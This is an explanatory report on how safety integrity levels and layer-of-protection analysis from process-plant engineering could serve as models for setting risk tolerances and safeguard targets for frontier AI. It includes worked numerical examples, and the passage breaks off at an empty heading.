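# Safety integrity levels and layer-of-protection analysis as models for frontier AI risk and control targets

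## Paired risk and control targets, and why industrial safety is a model for them

Engineers in chemical plants and other hazardous industries use safety integrity levels and layer-of-protection analysis to decide how reliable a safeguard has to be. A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades of reliability in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment that first appeared in 1998. Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) divides the protection a plant needs among several safeguards. With both tools, engineers start from a limit on risk and work back to the equipment needed to meet it. Some researchers want the companies that build the most capable AI models to do the same, by stating how much risk they accept and deriving from that figure how strong the safeguards must be on a model with a given dangerous ability.

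### Basic terms

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a toxic gas or a heavy rotating part. Severity is the size of the harm, in deaths, injuries or money, and frequency is how often the harm happens, usually per year. Risk combines the two. *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen's (2026) lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, expresses the risk of an event as its frequency multiplied by its range of possible consequences. The notes use a washing machine to explain these terms. The hazards are the rotating drum and the water. The hazardous event is the door opening while the machine runs, and the consequences range from a wet floor to crushed fingers.

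AI researchers use nearly the same definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) points out that ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That definition can't be used to work out how reliable a valve must be, because the industrial method needs a probability and a stated harm.

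A safety function is an action that must occur when a dangerous condition arises. In an overview of its standard IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission gives the example of a valve that should open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, so that the vessel does not rupture. A separate requirement specifies how reliably this must happen (IEC, 2022). Each rise to that pressure is a demand on the function. The function's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average probability that the valve stays shut on a demand.

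A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model's capabilities from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or protecting it against theft. A classifier is a program that sorts requests or answers into harmless and harmful so that the developer can block the harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past the safeguards, for instance to obtain instructions for building a weapon.

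### Turning a risk limit into two thresholds

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will manage the risks of more capable models. The frameworks mostly consist of if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to apply certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous capability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that this procedure does not measure risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Ziosi's group compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards and similarly concluded that the capability thresholds were only implicitly connected to likelihood and severity, and that it was unclear whether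 a given tier meant the same level of risk in different domains.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose to put the missing quantity first. Their paper came out in February 2025 from SaferAI, a French non-profit. (Murray works there too, and Campos is a co-author of the comparison with international standards, so the criticisms and the proposal are less independent of each other than three separate papers might suggest.)

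Under the proposal, a developer first sets a risk tolerance, which is the highest frequency or probability of a stated harm that it will accept. Preferably, the developer quantifies both the harm and its probability, as in less than a given percentage chance per year of a given amount of economic damage. If the harm can't sensibly be quantified, the developer describes a scenario in words and gives a number only for its probability. One example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

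Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the figure, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it limits catastrophic aircraft failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Until regulators do so for AI, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their own figures. Current practice is some way from this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve developers below 25% on defining a tolerance in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

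No test of a model gives a result in damage per year, so a tolerance is of little use in daily work until someone translates it. Campos and colleagues translate it into two kinds of measurement:

- A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of the level of risk. The main one is a model's score on a test of dangerous capability, though developers should also watch signs outside the company, such as growing use of language models by criminals.
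- A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the number of jailbroken interactions per month.

The thresholds on these indicators come in pairs. When a model reaches the KRI threshold, its safeguards must meet the matching KCI threshold, and a developer whose safeguards fall short must pause development until they meet it. Developers would measure both indicators repeatedly, during training and after release, because a new tool or prompting method can make a finished model more capable without further training.

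Some control indicators are much easier to measure than others. For safeguards on a deployed model, a developer can count successful jailbreaks or run a jailbreak benchmark. Security against theft may have no continuous scale, in which case Campos and colleagues would accept a graded security level, provided that outsiders audit it. They also want indicators for assurance processes, which are ways to show that a model capable of serious harm will not cause it. One possible indicator is the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer faithfully. When the paper appeared, no assurance process offered strong guarantees for large language models, so developers had no established way to meet a target for this kind of indicator.

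### The three-way relation

Tolerance, KRI threshold and KCI threshold depend on one another: once a developer fixes any two, the third follows. Campos and colleagues put this in words, but a simplified formula makes it easier to see. Let D be the yearly frequency of the harm if a model at the KRI threshold had no safeguards, let P be the probability that the safeguards fail to stop an attempt that would otherwise cause the harm, and let T be the tolerance. The developer stays within its tolerance if

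D × P ≤ T

In an invented example, the model would lead to the harm once in five years without safeguards, so D is 0.2 a year. The developer tolerates the harm once in a hundred years, so T is 0.01 a year. P can then be at most 0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 0.05. This means the safeguards may fail on at most one attempt in twenty, and the KCI threshold has to be a test result that shows they fail no more often than that.

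If the best safeguards anyone can build fail on one attempt in ten, the same tolerance limits D to 0.1 a year, and the developer has to stop at a less capable model. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual case because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so a developer mostly has to take its safeguards as given and vary the capabilities.

The relation can also be used to work out the tolerance implied by a developer's choices, even if the developer never set one. If the company releases the first model (D of 0.2) with the weaker safeguards (P of 0.1), it has accepted the harm at a frequency of 0.02 a year, or once in fifty years, even if nobody there calculated it. Campos and colleagues complain that developers currently set their tolerance this way, through their choice of safeguards, and that outsiders mostly cannot work out what it is.

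All of this requires a way to get from a test score to D. A risk model provides one. It is a scenario that breaks the path from a model's capability to actual harm into steps and assigns a probability or a quantity to each. Campos and colleagues suggest getting these numbers from a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. The organisers might ask which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it added ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company. The tasks that experts pick would make up a benchmark whose scores can be related to real-world risk.

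A tolerance may also have to cover several scenarios at once. Campos and colleagues treat it as a budget that a developer can divide unevenly among them. For example, a company that wants a strong coding model might assign a larger share to AI-enabled cyberattacks, leaving less for the other scenarios.

### The Cybench example

Campos and colleagues give an example of a complete pair, which they label fictional. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the risk of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 hacking exercises from four competitions. Security level 3 comes from the research organisation RAND's scale of how hard a model is to steal.

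Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the example that establishing such quantitative links "remains challenging" with current methods. They go further in the conclusion, writing that researchers lack a detailed understanding of how the harms would come about in the real world, and that existing methods cannot rigorously show that a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. This is a large concession, because the pairs are meant to support that claim, and the paper so far supplies the form of the argument without the numbers.

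Another weakness of the example is that its only control is security against theft. A customer can misuse a model through the ordinary interface without stealing it, so a realistic version would need a second control threshold, on jailbreaks or account monitoring.

The benchmark's other weakness is that it is out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's chapter on cyber capabilities, both that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 solved every exercise in a 35-exercise subset of Cybench. Models are now well past the 60% mark, and a benchmark on which they score 100% cannot distinguish a model that has just mastered it from one that is much more dangerous. The three-way relation calls for stronger safeguards as D rises, but D can keep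 rising after the indicator reaches its maximum. Developers then need a harder test and new expert estimates to go with it.

SaferAI has since made a serious attempt at this estimation. Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each combines the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage per success into an expected yearly loss. They then asked how each factor would change with an AI model's scores on Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the scenarios, and language models prompted to act as experts produced estimates at larger scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the AI available at the time than without AI.

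The experts' answers on quantities such as the number of attackers varied much more than their answers on probabilities, and the spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This complicates setting thresholds, because the capabilities that most need them are at the hard end. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They publish the figures so that experts can see where they disagree, which is a reasonable but more modest aim than setting a control target. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a companion paper, describes comprehensive risk modelling for AI as "still in its infancy" (2025). Estimates of this kind also inform D, so a developer would still need to find P, the failure probability of its safeguards.

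### The parallel with a process plant

Process engineers have long worked with the same three quantities. They use hazard analysis to determine what a safety function must do and how often the plant will need it, and the tolerable risk then determines how often the function may fail. According to Lundteigen, the frequency of the hazardous event equals the demand rate multiplied by the PFD. If the pressure in a vessel reaches the danger point once a year and the protection fails on one demand in 200, the hazardous event occurs about once in 200 years. Engineers can therefore divide the tolerable frequency by the demand rate to get the permitted PFD, which falls within one of the four SILs, and use LOPA to spread the required risk reduction across several safeguards. The demand rate corresponds to D and the PFD to P. A KCI threshold is, in effect, an attempt to state a permitted PFD for the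 safeguards on an AI model.

Other researchers have noticed the resemblance. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) recommends giving each hazard that needs risk reduction a safety function with a target SIL, and criticizes AI researchers for doing little to adapt the techniques of system safety engineering. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see a potential analogue of SILs in AI developers' existing levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. They think equivalent industry standards for frontier AI could be useful, but note that safety engineers have long had reservations about SILs and that many quantitative methods may not work well for systems this uncertain. The analogy is also loose, because a SIL states how reliable a safety function must be, while a developer's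 capability level states what a model can do, and the if-then commitments don't quantify how strong the safeguards must be.

An engineer can estimate a valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD) by starting from records of how often similar valves have failed. AI developers have no comparable records for a classifier or for refusal training. Unlike steam pressure on a valve, the demands on these safeguards often come from people trying to defeat them. This leaves open how much of the industrial method can be applied without failure-rate data.

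## From a tolerable risk to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 is a general standard that individual industries have adapted. The version for process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, is IEC 61511. According to Lundteigen, manufacturers of sensors and controllers mostly follow IEC 61508, while plant owners and their engineering contractors follow IEC 61511. IEC 61508 does not set a SIL for any safety function. Its fifth part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), describes several methods for deriving the level from a risk assessment, and companies may use others.

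### The risk without the safety function

Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the machinery that could cause harm, which the standard calls the equipment under control. It can be a single tank, a train or an entire plant. Lundteigen advises splitting something as large as a ship into several parts, because the hazards in the hull differ from those in the engine room. The propeller on its own would be too small a part, since the analysis would miss how it interacts with the engine. Safety functions stay outside the boundary because engineers don't yet know which ones the equipment needs.

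The starting risk takes into account the ordinary control system, which keeps pressures and levels steady in normal operation. A company could therefore make its risk look much lower by claiming that this system almost never fails. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), since replaced by a 2016 edition, limits this claim. Unless the company builds the control system to the standard for safety equipment, it may not assume fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years.

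A team then works out what can go wrong. In a common method called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), specialists go through the plant section by section and combine a physical quantity, such as flow or pressure, with a guide word, such as "no", "more" or "reverse". For a tank that separates gas from liquid, "more pressure" leads them to ask what could raise the pressure. The outlet valve could close by mistake, for example, and at worst this could cause an explosion. The team estimates how often each event would happen and how much harm it would do.

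Because not every dangerous event injures someone, IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), a technical report on machinery, accounts for how likely a person is to be within reach of the hazard and how likely they are to avoid harm. In an invented example, a machine starts unexpectedly once every two years, a worker is within reach 10% of the time, and a worker within reach gets clear half the time. Without a safety function, injuries would occur 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 times a year, or once in 40 years.

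### The tolerated frequency

IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable in a given context, based on the current values of society. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that the definition does not specify who accepts the risk or how to determine society's values. When Ladkin wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads, and people kept driving. By the standard's definition, the risk was therefore tolerable and the roads were safe, and the same would be true in any country at any number of deaths.

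Companies set their own numerical limits for tolerable risk, since the definition doesn't give one. They draw on the law, regulators' guidance, industry standards, expert advice and discussions with the people involved. Lundteigen gives the example of the offshore oil and gas industry, which often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes or the control room, no more than once in 10,000 years. The limit for a single event that could cause such a loss, like a gas explosion after overpressure, is typically ten times stricter, because several different events could cause the same loss.

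A limit that protects a person must be divided in a similar way. IEC describes a target for the most exposed employee that covers all the risks of the job, so each safety function can account for only part of it. If the limit on a worker's yearly risk of death were 1 in 10,000 and the worker faced ten equal hazards, each hazard could contribute 1 in 100,000. Members of the public usually get a stricter limit than employees.

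### The risk reduction factor

The risk reduction factor is the frequency without the safety function divided by the tolerated frequency. Lundteigen works through the case of a tank whose pressure would exceed its design limit once in 5 years. The company tolerates this once in 10,000 years, so the factor is

(1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000

For a single safety function, the permitted PFD follows from

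hazard frequency = demand frequency × PFD

With 0.2 demands a year and a tolerated frequency of 0.0001 a year, the PFD can be at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005. This is 1 ÷ 2,000, the reciprocal of the risk reduction factor.

Engineers then allocate the reduction. They can assign all of it to one function that fails on no more than one demand in 2,000. They can also split it between two independent functions, which are often easier to build because each can be less reliable. If one has a PFD of 0.01 and the other a PFD of 0.05, the first fails on one demand in 100 and the second fails on one in 20 of those occasions, so both fail together on one demand in 2,000.

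The second function can be mechanical. In another of Lundteigen's examples, an outlet valve closes by mistake once a year and the required factor is 1,000. An electronic shutdown function contributes a factor of 100, and a mechanical relief valve contributes the remaining 10. Only the shutdown function receives a SIL, because the standards do not cover the design of purely mechanical equipment.

Both the multiplication and the formula above it are valid only if the failures are independent. IEC warns about cases where a control system failure creates the demand and the protection contains similar equipment. The fault that raised the pressure may also have disabled the function that should relieve it, so hazardous events will be more frequent than the formula predicts.

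The result is also only as accurate as the estimated demand frequency. If the outlet valve closes twice a year instead of once, hazardous events happen twice as often, even if the safety functions are as reliable as designed. IEC 61511 therefore requires plant operators to compare the actual demand rate with the rate they assumed. Lundteigen adds that the calculation for the first tank contains no margin for uncertainty or lack of knowledge, so a cautious company would aim for a factor above 2,000.

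### The four levels

The last step is to look up the PFD in the SIL table. The last column converts the hourly failure rates into years.

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
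| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |

A single function with a PFD of 0.0005 falls under SIL 3. Engineers could instead use two functions, with PFDs of 0.05 and 0.01. The first falls under SIL 1. The second is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen assigns it the stricter level, SIL 2.

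IEC 61511 allows a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system together to meet a SIL 3 requirement. The worst permitted PFDs in the table are just under 0.01 for SIL 2 and just under 0.1 for SIL 1, and their product is just under 0.001, the top of the SIL 3 range.

Each SIL covers a tenfold range of PFD, so the level alone is a coarse specification. A function with a PFD of 0.0009 is within SIL 3, but on the first tank it would allow overpressure at 0.2 × 0.0009 = 0.00018 a year, or about once in 5,600 years, which is more often than the once in 10,000 years the company tolerates. An engineer who needs to reduce the frequency of overpressure by a factor of 2,000 therefore has to specify the PFD as well as the level.

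### Low, high and continuous demand

A safety function is in low-demand mode if it has to act no more than once a year on average, and in high-demand mode if it has to act more often. In continuous mode, it keeps the equipment safe all the time as part of normal operation. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, a help page that reproduces explanations from IEC, gives three examples of continuous mode: speed control on machinery, burner control in a furnace and fly-by-wire control of an aircraft.

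The mode matters because it affects how faults are discovered. An emergency valve may stay open for years, and if it seizes, nobody notices until a test or an emergency. The danger therefore depends on the probability that the valve has already failed when an emergency comes. The PFD is this probability averaged over time. The probability is lowest just after a test or repair and rises until the next one.

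When a function that acts every few minutes fails, the next demand follows almost at once, and the hazardous event happens unless something else intervenes. The frequency of the hazardous event is then roughly the rate at which the function develops dangerous faults, whether there are a thousand demands a year or a million. The low-demand formula would give absurd results here because it treats every demand as a fresh chance of failure, when in fact the function works until it breaks and the first demand afterwards reveals the fault. With 10,000 demands a year and an average PFD of 0.001, the formula predicts ten hazardous events a year.

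The two measures in the table agree at one demand a year, the boundary between them. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, a paper on particle accelerators, points out that a year has roughly 10,000 hours. A function with a PFD of 0.0001 and one demand a year allows a hazardous event once in 10,000 years, or about 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is also the upper end of SIL 4 in the hourly column.

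The boundary between low and high demand doesn't always decide which measure engineers use. IEC's report on machinery first treats every function as high-demand. Engineers consider only at the end whether the low-demand measure would suit the function, based on the number of demands and whether regular tests are feasible.

AI safeguards fit neither mode neatly. People may try to misuse a popular model many times a day, which the standard defines as high demand. But a classifier that lets through one harmful request in a hundred can fail on one request and work on the next, rather than breaking down and staying broken. More attempts therefore lead to more failures, so the probability of failure per attempt is more informative than the number of failures per hour.

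### The lower limit on failure probability

The table stops at a PFD of 0.00001 because IEC sets that figure as the lowest target for a function that one electronic system carries out. The corresponding limit in the other modes is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour. These limits reflect what relatively complex systems, such as programmable electronics, can currently achieve. A very simple device might do better. Engineers can't get below the limit by duplicating parts within the system, because it applies to the system as a whole.

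Multiplying the failure probabilities of two controllers accounts only for random hardware faults that occur independently in each. If two identical controllers each fail on one demand in 1,000, the multiplication gives a one-in-a-million chance that both fail together. If both run the same faulty program, however, they fail on the same demand.

Suppose a plant would release toxic gas once a year without protection, and its owner tolerates one release in a million years. The required risk reduction factor is 1,000,000, so a single function would need a PFD of 0.000001. Lundteigen writes that engineers treat a PFD below 0.00001 as unrealistic and redesign instead. They might keep less gas on site or remove the cause of the release. They might also add an independent safeguard of a different kind so that no single function has to provide the whole reduction.

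IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, tells companies to avoid single SIL 4 functions where reasonably practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and to maintain over the life of a plant. If an analysis shows that one is needed, the company should first consider a safer process or additional layers of protection. If it still chooses a SIL 4 function, it must explicitly demonstrate by analysis and testing that the function meets the target. Failing that, it needs both extensive operating experience with the components and enough data on their hardware failures. Railway signalling, by contrast, relies on SIL 4 functions because few other systems on a railway could take over part of the risk reduction.

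A function with a PFD of 0.1 or more is too unreliable to have a SIL. IEC 61511 uses the same boundary for the ordinary control system. A company may count that system as protection against events that start elsewhere, but the system must meet the requirements for safety equipment to be credited with a risk reduction factor of 10 or more.

### How severity enters

The PFD formula accounts for severity only through the tolerable frequency, which is lower for worse harms. IEC's report on machinery sorts injuries into classes, such as scratches that need only first aid and reversible injuries that need a doctor, and gives each class its own tolerable frequency. Engineers generally avoid expressing severity as a number with a unit, so they don't have to decide how many broken arms equal one death. However, the ratio between two tolerable frequencies still implies some view on how much worse one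 harm is than another.

Suppose that a company tolerates a reversible injury once in 100 years, one death once in 10,000 years and several deaths once in 100,000 years. An event that would happen once in 5 years without protection must then become 20 times less frequent if it causes a reversible injury, 2,000 times if it kills one person and 20,000 times if it kills several. If a single safety function provides all of this reduction, it must reach SIL 1 for the injury, SIL 3 for one death and SIL 4 for several deaths.

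For accidents that could kill many people, companies often plot the limit as a line on a graph. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths N, and the vertical axis shows the tolerated frequency F of accidents with at least that many. Both scales are logarithmic, and the line is normally straight. If a company tolerates accidents with one or more deaths once in 1,000 years and the line has a slope of −1, it tolerates ten or more deaths once in 10,000 years. With a slope of −2, the limit for ten or more deaths is once in 100,000 years. A company that chooses the steeper line is more averse to large accidents and counts ten deaths in one explosion as worse than ten accidents that each kill one person.

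Many companies use a risk matrix instead, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. In one of Lundteigen's scales, likelihood has five steps, from "extremely unlikely" to one or more times a year, and severity ranges from minor injuries to several deaths and the loss of the whole facility. Colours mark which combinations are unacceptable. If an event has different ratings for deaths, pollution and financial loss, the team uses the worst. Reducing either the likelihood or the severity moves the event towards the acceptable part of the grid. A matrix only ranks events unless the team assigns frequencies to its steps, so it cannot by itself show that a function needs a PFD of 0.0005.

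A risk graph is a decision tree for choosing a SIL. The user typically answers how bad the injury would be, how often people are in the danger area, whether they could escape, and how often the event would occur without the safety function. Each answer selects a branch, and the end of the path gives the required SIL. Some tools replace the branches with points and sum them. This works because the underlying quantities multiply, so their logarithms can be added.

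Both tools are quick to use but can be overcautious. IEC explains that their designers may set the ranges so that even a case at the worst end of every range would meet the risk limit. Very few real cases are at the worst end on every one. If three of the answers each cover a factor of ten and a typical case lies in the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the graph overstates that case's risk about thirtyfold, which is more than the width of one SIL.

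Another drawback is that the tolerance is hidden. A user of a risk graph can arrive at SIL 2 without seeing a tolerated frequency, because the graph's designer has already built one in. Campos and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI developers. With the industrial tools, however, engineers can recover the hidden figure, because the levels at the ends of the branches correspond to numerical failure rates. IEC's report on machinery derives the risk limits built into common graphs and matrices in this way.

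IEC's report acknowledges that companies often modify or override the calculated level, and for good reasons. A regulator or national guideline may require a particular safety function or level regardless of the risk analysis. Lundteigen therefore calls the approach risk-informed rather than risk-based.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires companies to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so a company that has met its risk limit may still have to do more. Ladkin traces the term to the 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which Lord Asquith gave guidance on what "reasonably practicable" means. The principle became part of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The British safety regulator uses IEC 61508 to assess whether the owner of a safety-critical system has complied.

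ALARP divides risk into three regions. At the top, the risk is unacceptable and the company must reduce it whatever the cost. At the bottom, it is broadly acceptable and nobody expects further measures. In between, a company may accept the risk only if the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

For example, suppose an explosion would cause £50 million of harm and existing safeguards hold its frequency at once in 10,000 years, just within the limit. An extra valve would make the explosion ten times rarer, preventing an expected £4,500 of harm a year, or £90,000 over the plant's 20-year life. If the valve costs £100,000, the company should install it, since the cost is only slightly above the benefit, but if it costs £5 million, the company has a good case for leaving it out. There is no exact ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but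 Lundteigen's rule of thumb is that companies should spend more when the risk is close to the unacceptable region.

Under the ALARP principle, the risk reduction factor is a minimum. The proposed AI thresholds, described by the condition D × P ≤ T, have no equivalent principle, so a developer who meets the condition with a modest model and weak safeguards has no further obligation. Under ALARP, that developer would also have to add any cheap safeguard that made a worthwhile difference.

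### What a SIL measures

A SIL involves more than a PFD. A function with a calculated PFD of 0.0005 does not automatically meet SIL 3, because the calculation leaves out some kinds of failure, especially design and software errors, and depends on uncertain data. Each SIL therefore also comes with requirements for how engineers design, program and check the function, and these become stricter from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Carrone describes the level as a target that determines how rigorous the development has to be, and says that good development increases confidence but does not show that the system has met the target.

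A SIL also applies to one safety function, not to a whole system. The same controller may close a valve when pressure is too high, a SIL 2 function, and sound an alarm, a SIL 1 function. The shared hardware and software must then meet SIL 2 unless the engineers can show that the alarm function cannot interfere with the valve function. Manufacturers sell components with SIL certificates, but a certified sensor does not make a safety function reliable if the valve it controls is stuck.

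A safety integrity level (SIL) covers only dangerous failures, so it does not describe reliability in the everyday sense. A safety function that shuts down the plant every month for no reason may still meet its SIL. Engineers set a separate limit on these unneeded shutdowns.

Finally, the required SIL depends on how often an accident would happen as well as how severe it would be, so a high SIL does not mean that the hazard is especially severe. On the invented scale, the limit is once in 100,000 years for an accident that kills several people and once in 10,000 years for one that kills one person. An explosion that would kill several people once in 500 years without protection must be made 200 times less frequent, so SIL 2 is sufficient. A pressure release that would kill one person once in 5 years must be made 2,000 times less frequent, which requires SIL 3. The release needs the higher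 SIL because it would happen a hundred times as often as the explosion. If engineers fit a relief valve that stops nineteen out of twenty such releases, the electronic function needs to provide only a factor of 100, so the required SIL falls even though the release is as deadly as before.

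## How layer-of-protection analysis divides the work among safeguards

A pressure vessel can burst for several reasons, and a safeguard against one may be useless against another. Dividing a tolerable frequency by a single demand rate doesn't account for this. In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), engineers record in a table which safeguards count against each cause, then use the table to calculate how much protection is still missing.

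### Origin and purpose

LOPA comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), a branch of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. According to CCPS's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the book that set out the method for general use, companies used to decide how many safeguards a plant needed partly on the basis of emotional appeals or who argued loudest. A 1993 CCPS guideline contained an early version of LOPA, and several chemical companies developed it further on their own. They compared their methods at a 1997 conference in Atlanta. A year later, CCPS assembled a team from companies including Dow, DuPont and Shell to write the book.

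Some of these companies wanted a screening tool because a full quantitative risk assessment, which models many accident sequences and outcomes in detail, takes too much work to do for every hazard on a site. LOPA starts from the severe scenarios that a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) has already identified and picks out those that need more protection or closer analysis.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) places LOPA between risk graphs, which are simpler, and full quantitative assessment, which is more complex. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published the guidance after an overfilled petrol tank exploded at the Buncefield depot in 2005. The simpler methods need more pessimistic assumptions to make up for what they leave out. Many companies use a full assessment instead of LOPA when an accident could have several different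 outcomes or serious effects outside the site.

### The columns of the table

A team of specialists fills in the table at a workshop, using the HAZOP results. In Lundteigen's version, the first column names the impact event, the accident to prevent, such as "tank overpressure, with risk of explosion". The second lists the initiating events that could cause it, each in its own row, and the third gives their frequencies.

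The team usually takes the frequency of equipment failures from a company's standard values or a data handbook. It calculates the frequency of human errors by multiplying the number of times someone does a task each year by the probability of a mistake each time. For example, an operator who fills a vessel twice a year and makes a mistake one time in ten causes 0.2 initiating events a year.

Some tables also have a column for enabling conditions, which must be present for the cause to matter. For example, a storage tank can overflow only while someone is filling it. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, considers a tank that takes 24 hours to fill and is filled 50 times a year. Filling takes up 1,200 of the year's 8,760 hours, so Chambers multiplies the failure rate of the level gauge by 0.137. This factor is valid only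 if the gauge is known to be working when filling starts, because otherwise an earlier fault could cause an overflow. It doesn't apply to human errors, whose frequency already depends on the number of fillings.

The next columns list the safeguards: the ordinary control system, the electronic safety functions, and other layers such as mechanical relief valves. The team enters a PFD for each. If a safeguard does nothing against the cause in that row, the team enters 1, which leaves the result unchanged.

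After the safeguards come the conditional modifiers. These are the probabilities of circumstances that turn a release into the stated harm, such as the chance that escaping gas ignites or that someone is nearby. The last column is the frequency of the accident from that cause. In symbols, the total frequency F is

F = Σ (f × E × P₁ × P₂ × … × M₁ × M₂ × …)

For each cause, f is its yearly frequency, E is the probability of the enabling condition, the Ps are the PFDs of the layers and the Ms are the conditional modifiers. The formula multiplies the PFDs because the accident happens only if every layer fails, and it sums over all the causes because any one of them can lead to the accident.

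If F is above the tolerated frequency, the team divides the tolerated frequency by F to get the PFD that an additional safeguard must have. In Lundteigen's example, a tank with its existing layers would suffer the accident once in 833 years, and the company tolerates it once in 10,000 years. The accident is about 12 times too frequent, so a new function would need a PFD of 0.083 or less. Lundteigen adds one with a PFD of 0.05, which is in the range for SIL 1, and the frequency falls to about once in 16,700 years. Like the existing relief valve, the new function releases the tank's contents to the flare system, but it is electronic rather than mechanical. Because every extra function makes the plant more complex, the company could instead have improved an existing safeguard.

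### A worked example

Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, works through a table for a vessel of liquid hydrocarbon. If the vessel fills completely, the pressure can rupture it, and the escaping liquid may catch fire and kill a worker. The company tolerates this once in a million years.

The vessel can overfill in two ways. The automatic level control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, and an operator who controls the level by hand during start-up makes a mistake 0.2 times a year. Three protection layers already exist: a high-level alarm (PFD 0.1), a pressure controller that opens a vent (PFD 0.1) and a relief valve (PFD 0.01).

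| Cause | Frequency per year | Alarm | Pressure controller | Relief valve | Rupture and ignition | Person present | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level control fails | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Operator error at start-up | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Total | | | | | | | 0.00012 |

In the first row, the alarm gets no credit because it belongs to the level control that has failed, and the pressure controller gets none because it runs on the same control system. Only the relief valve gets credit. Operators on patrol are near the vessel about 10% of the time, so the probability that someone is present is 0.1.

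In the second row, the level control hasn't failed, so both the alarm and the pressure controller count, but the operator is always beside the vessel during start-up, so the last modifier is 1.

The total of 0.00012 per year is about once in 8,300 years, 120 times as often as the company tolerates. The company therefore needs an automatic high-pressure trip with a PFD of 0.000001 ÷ 0.00012 = 0.0083, which is SIL 2. The level control fails half as often as the operator makes a mistake, but it contributes five times as much to the total because two of the three layers don't work against it.

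The calculated risk depends heavily on judgement. For a vessel with a SIL 2 trip, Beedle calculates one death every 100,000 years under the strictest reading of the rules, which allows no modifiers and no credit for anything in a control system that has failed. Under the most lenient assumptions Beedle considers realistic, the figure for the same vessel is one death every 400 million years, which is 4,000 times less frequent.

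Beedle wants companies to think before they buy the equipment that a LOPA calls for, but doesn't want to change the rules. In this case, a smaller impeller in the feed pump would keep the pressure too low to rupture the vessel, and the company would no longer need the SIL 2 trip. A team looking only for the missing factor of 120 could easily overlook this option.

### What counts as a protection layer

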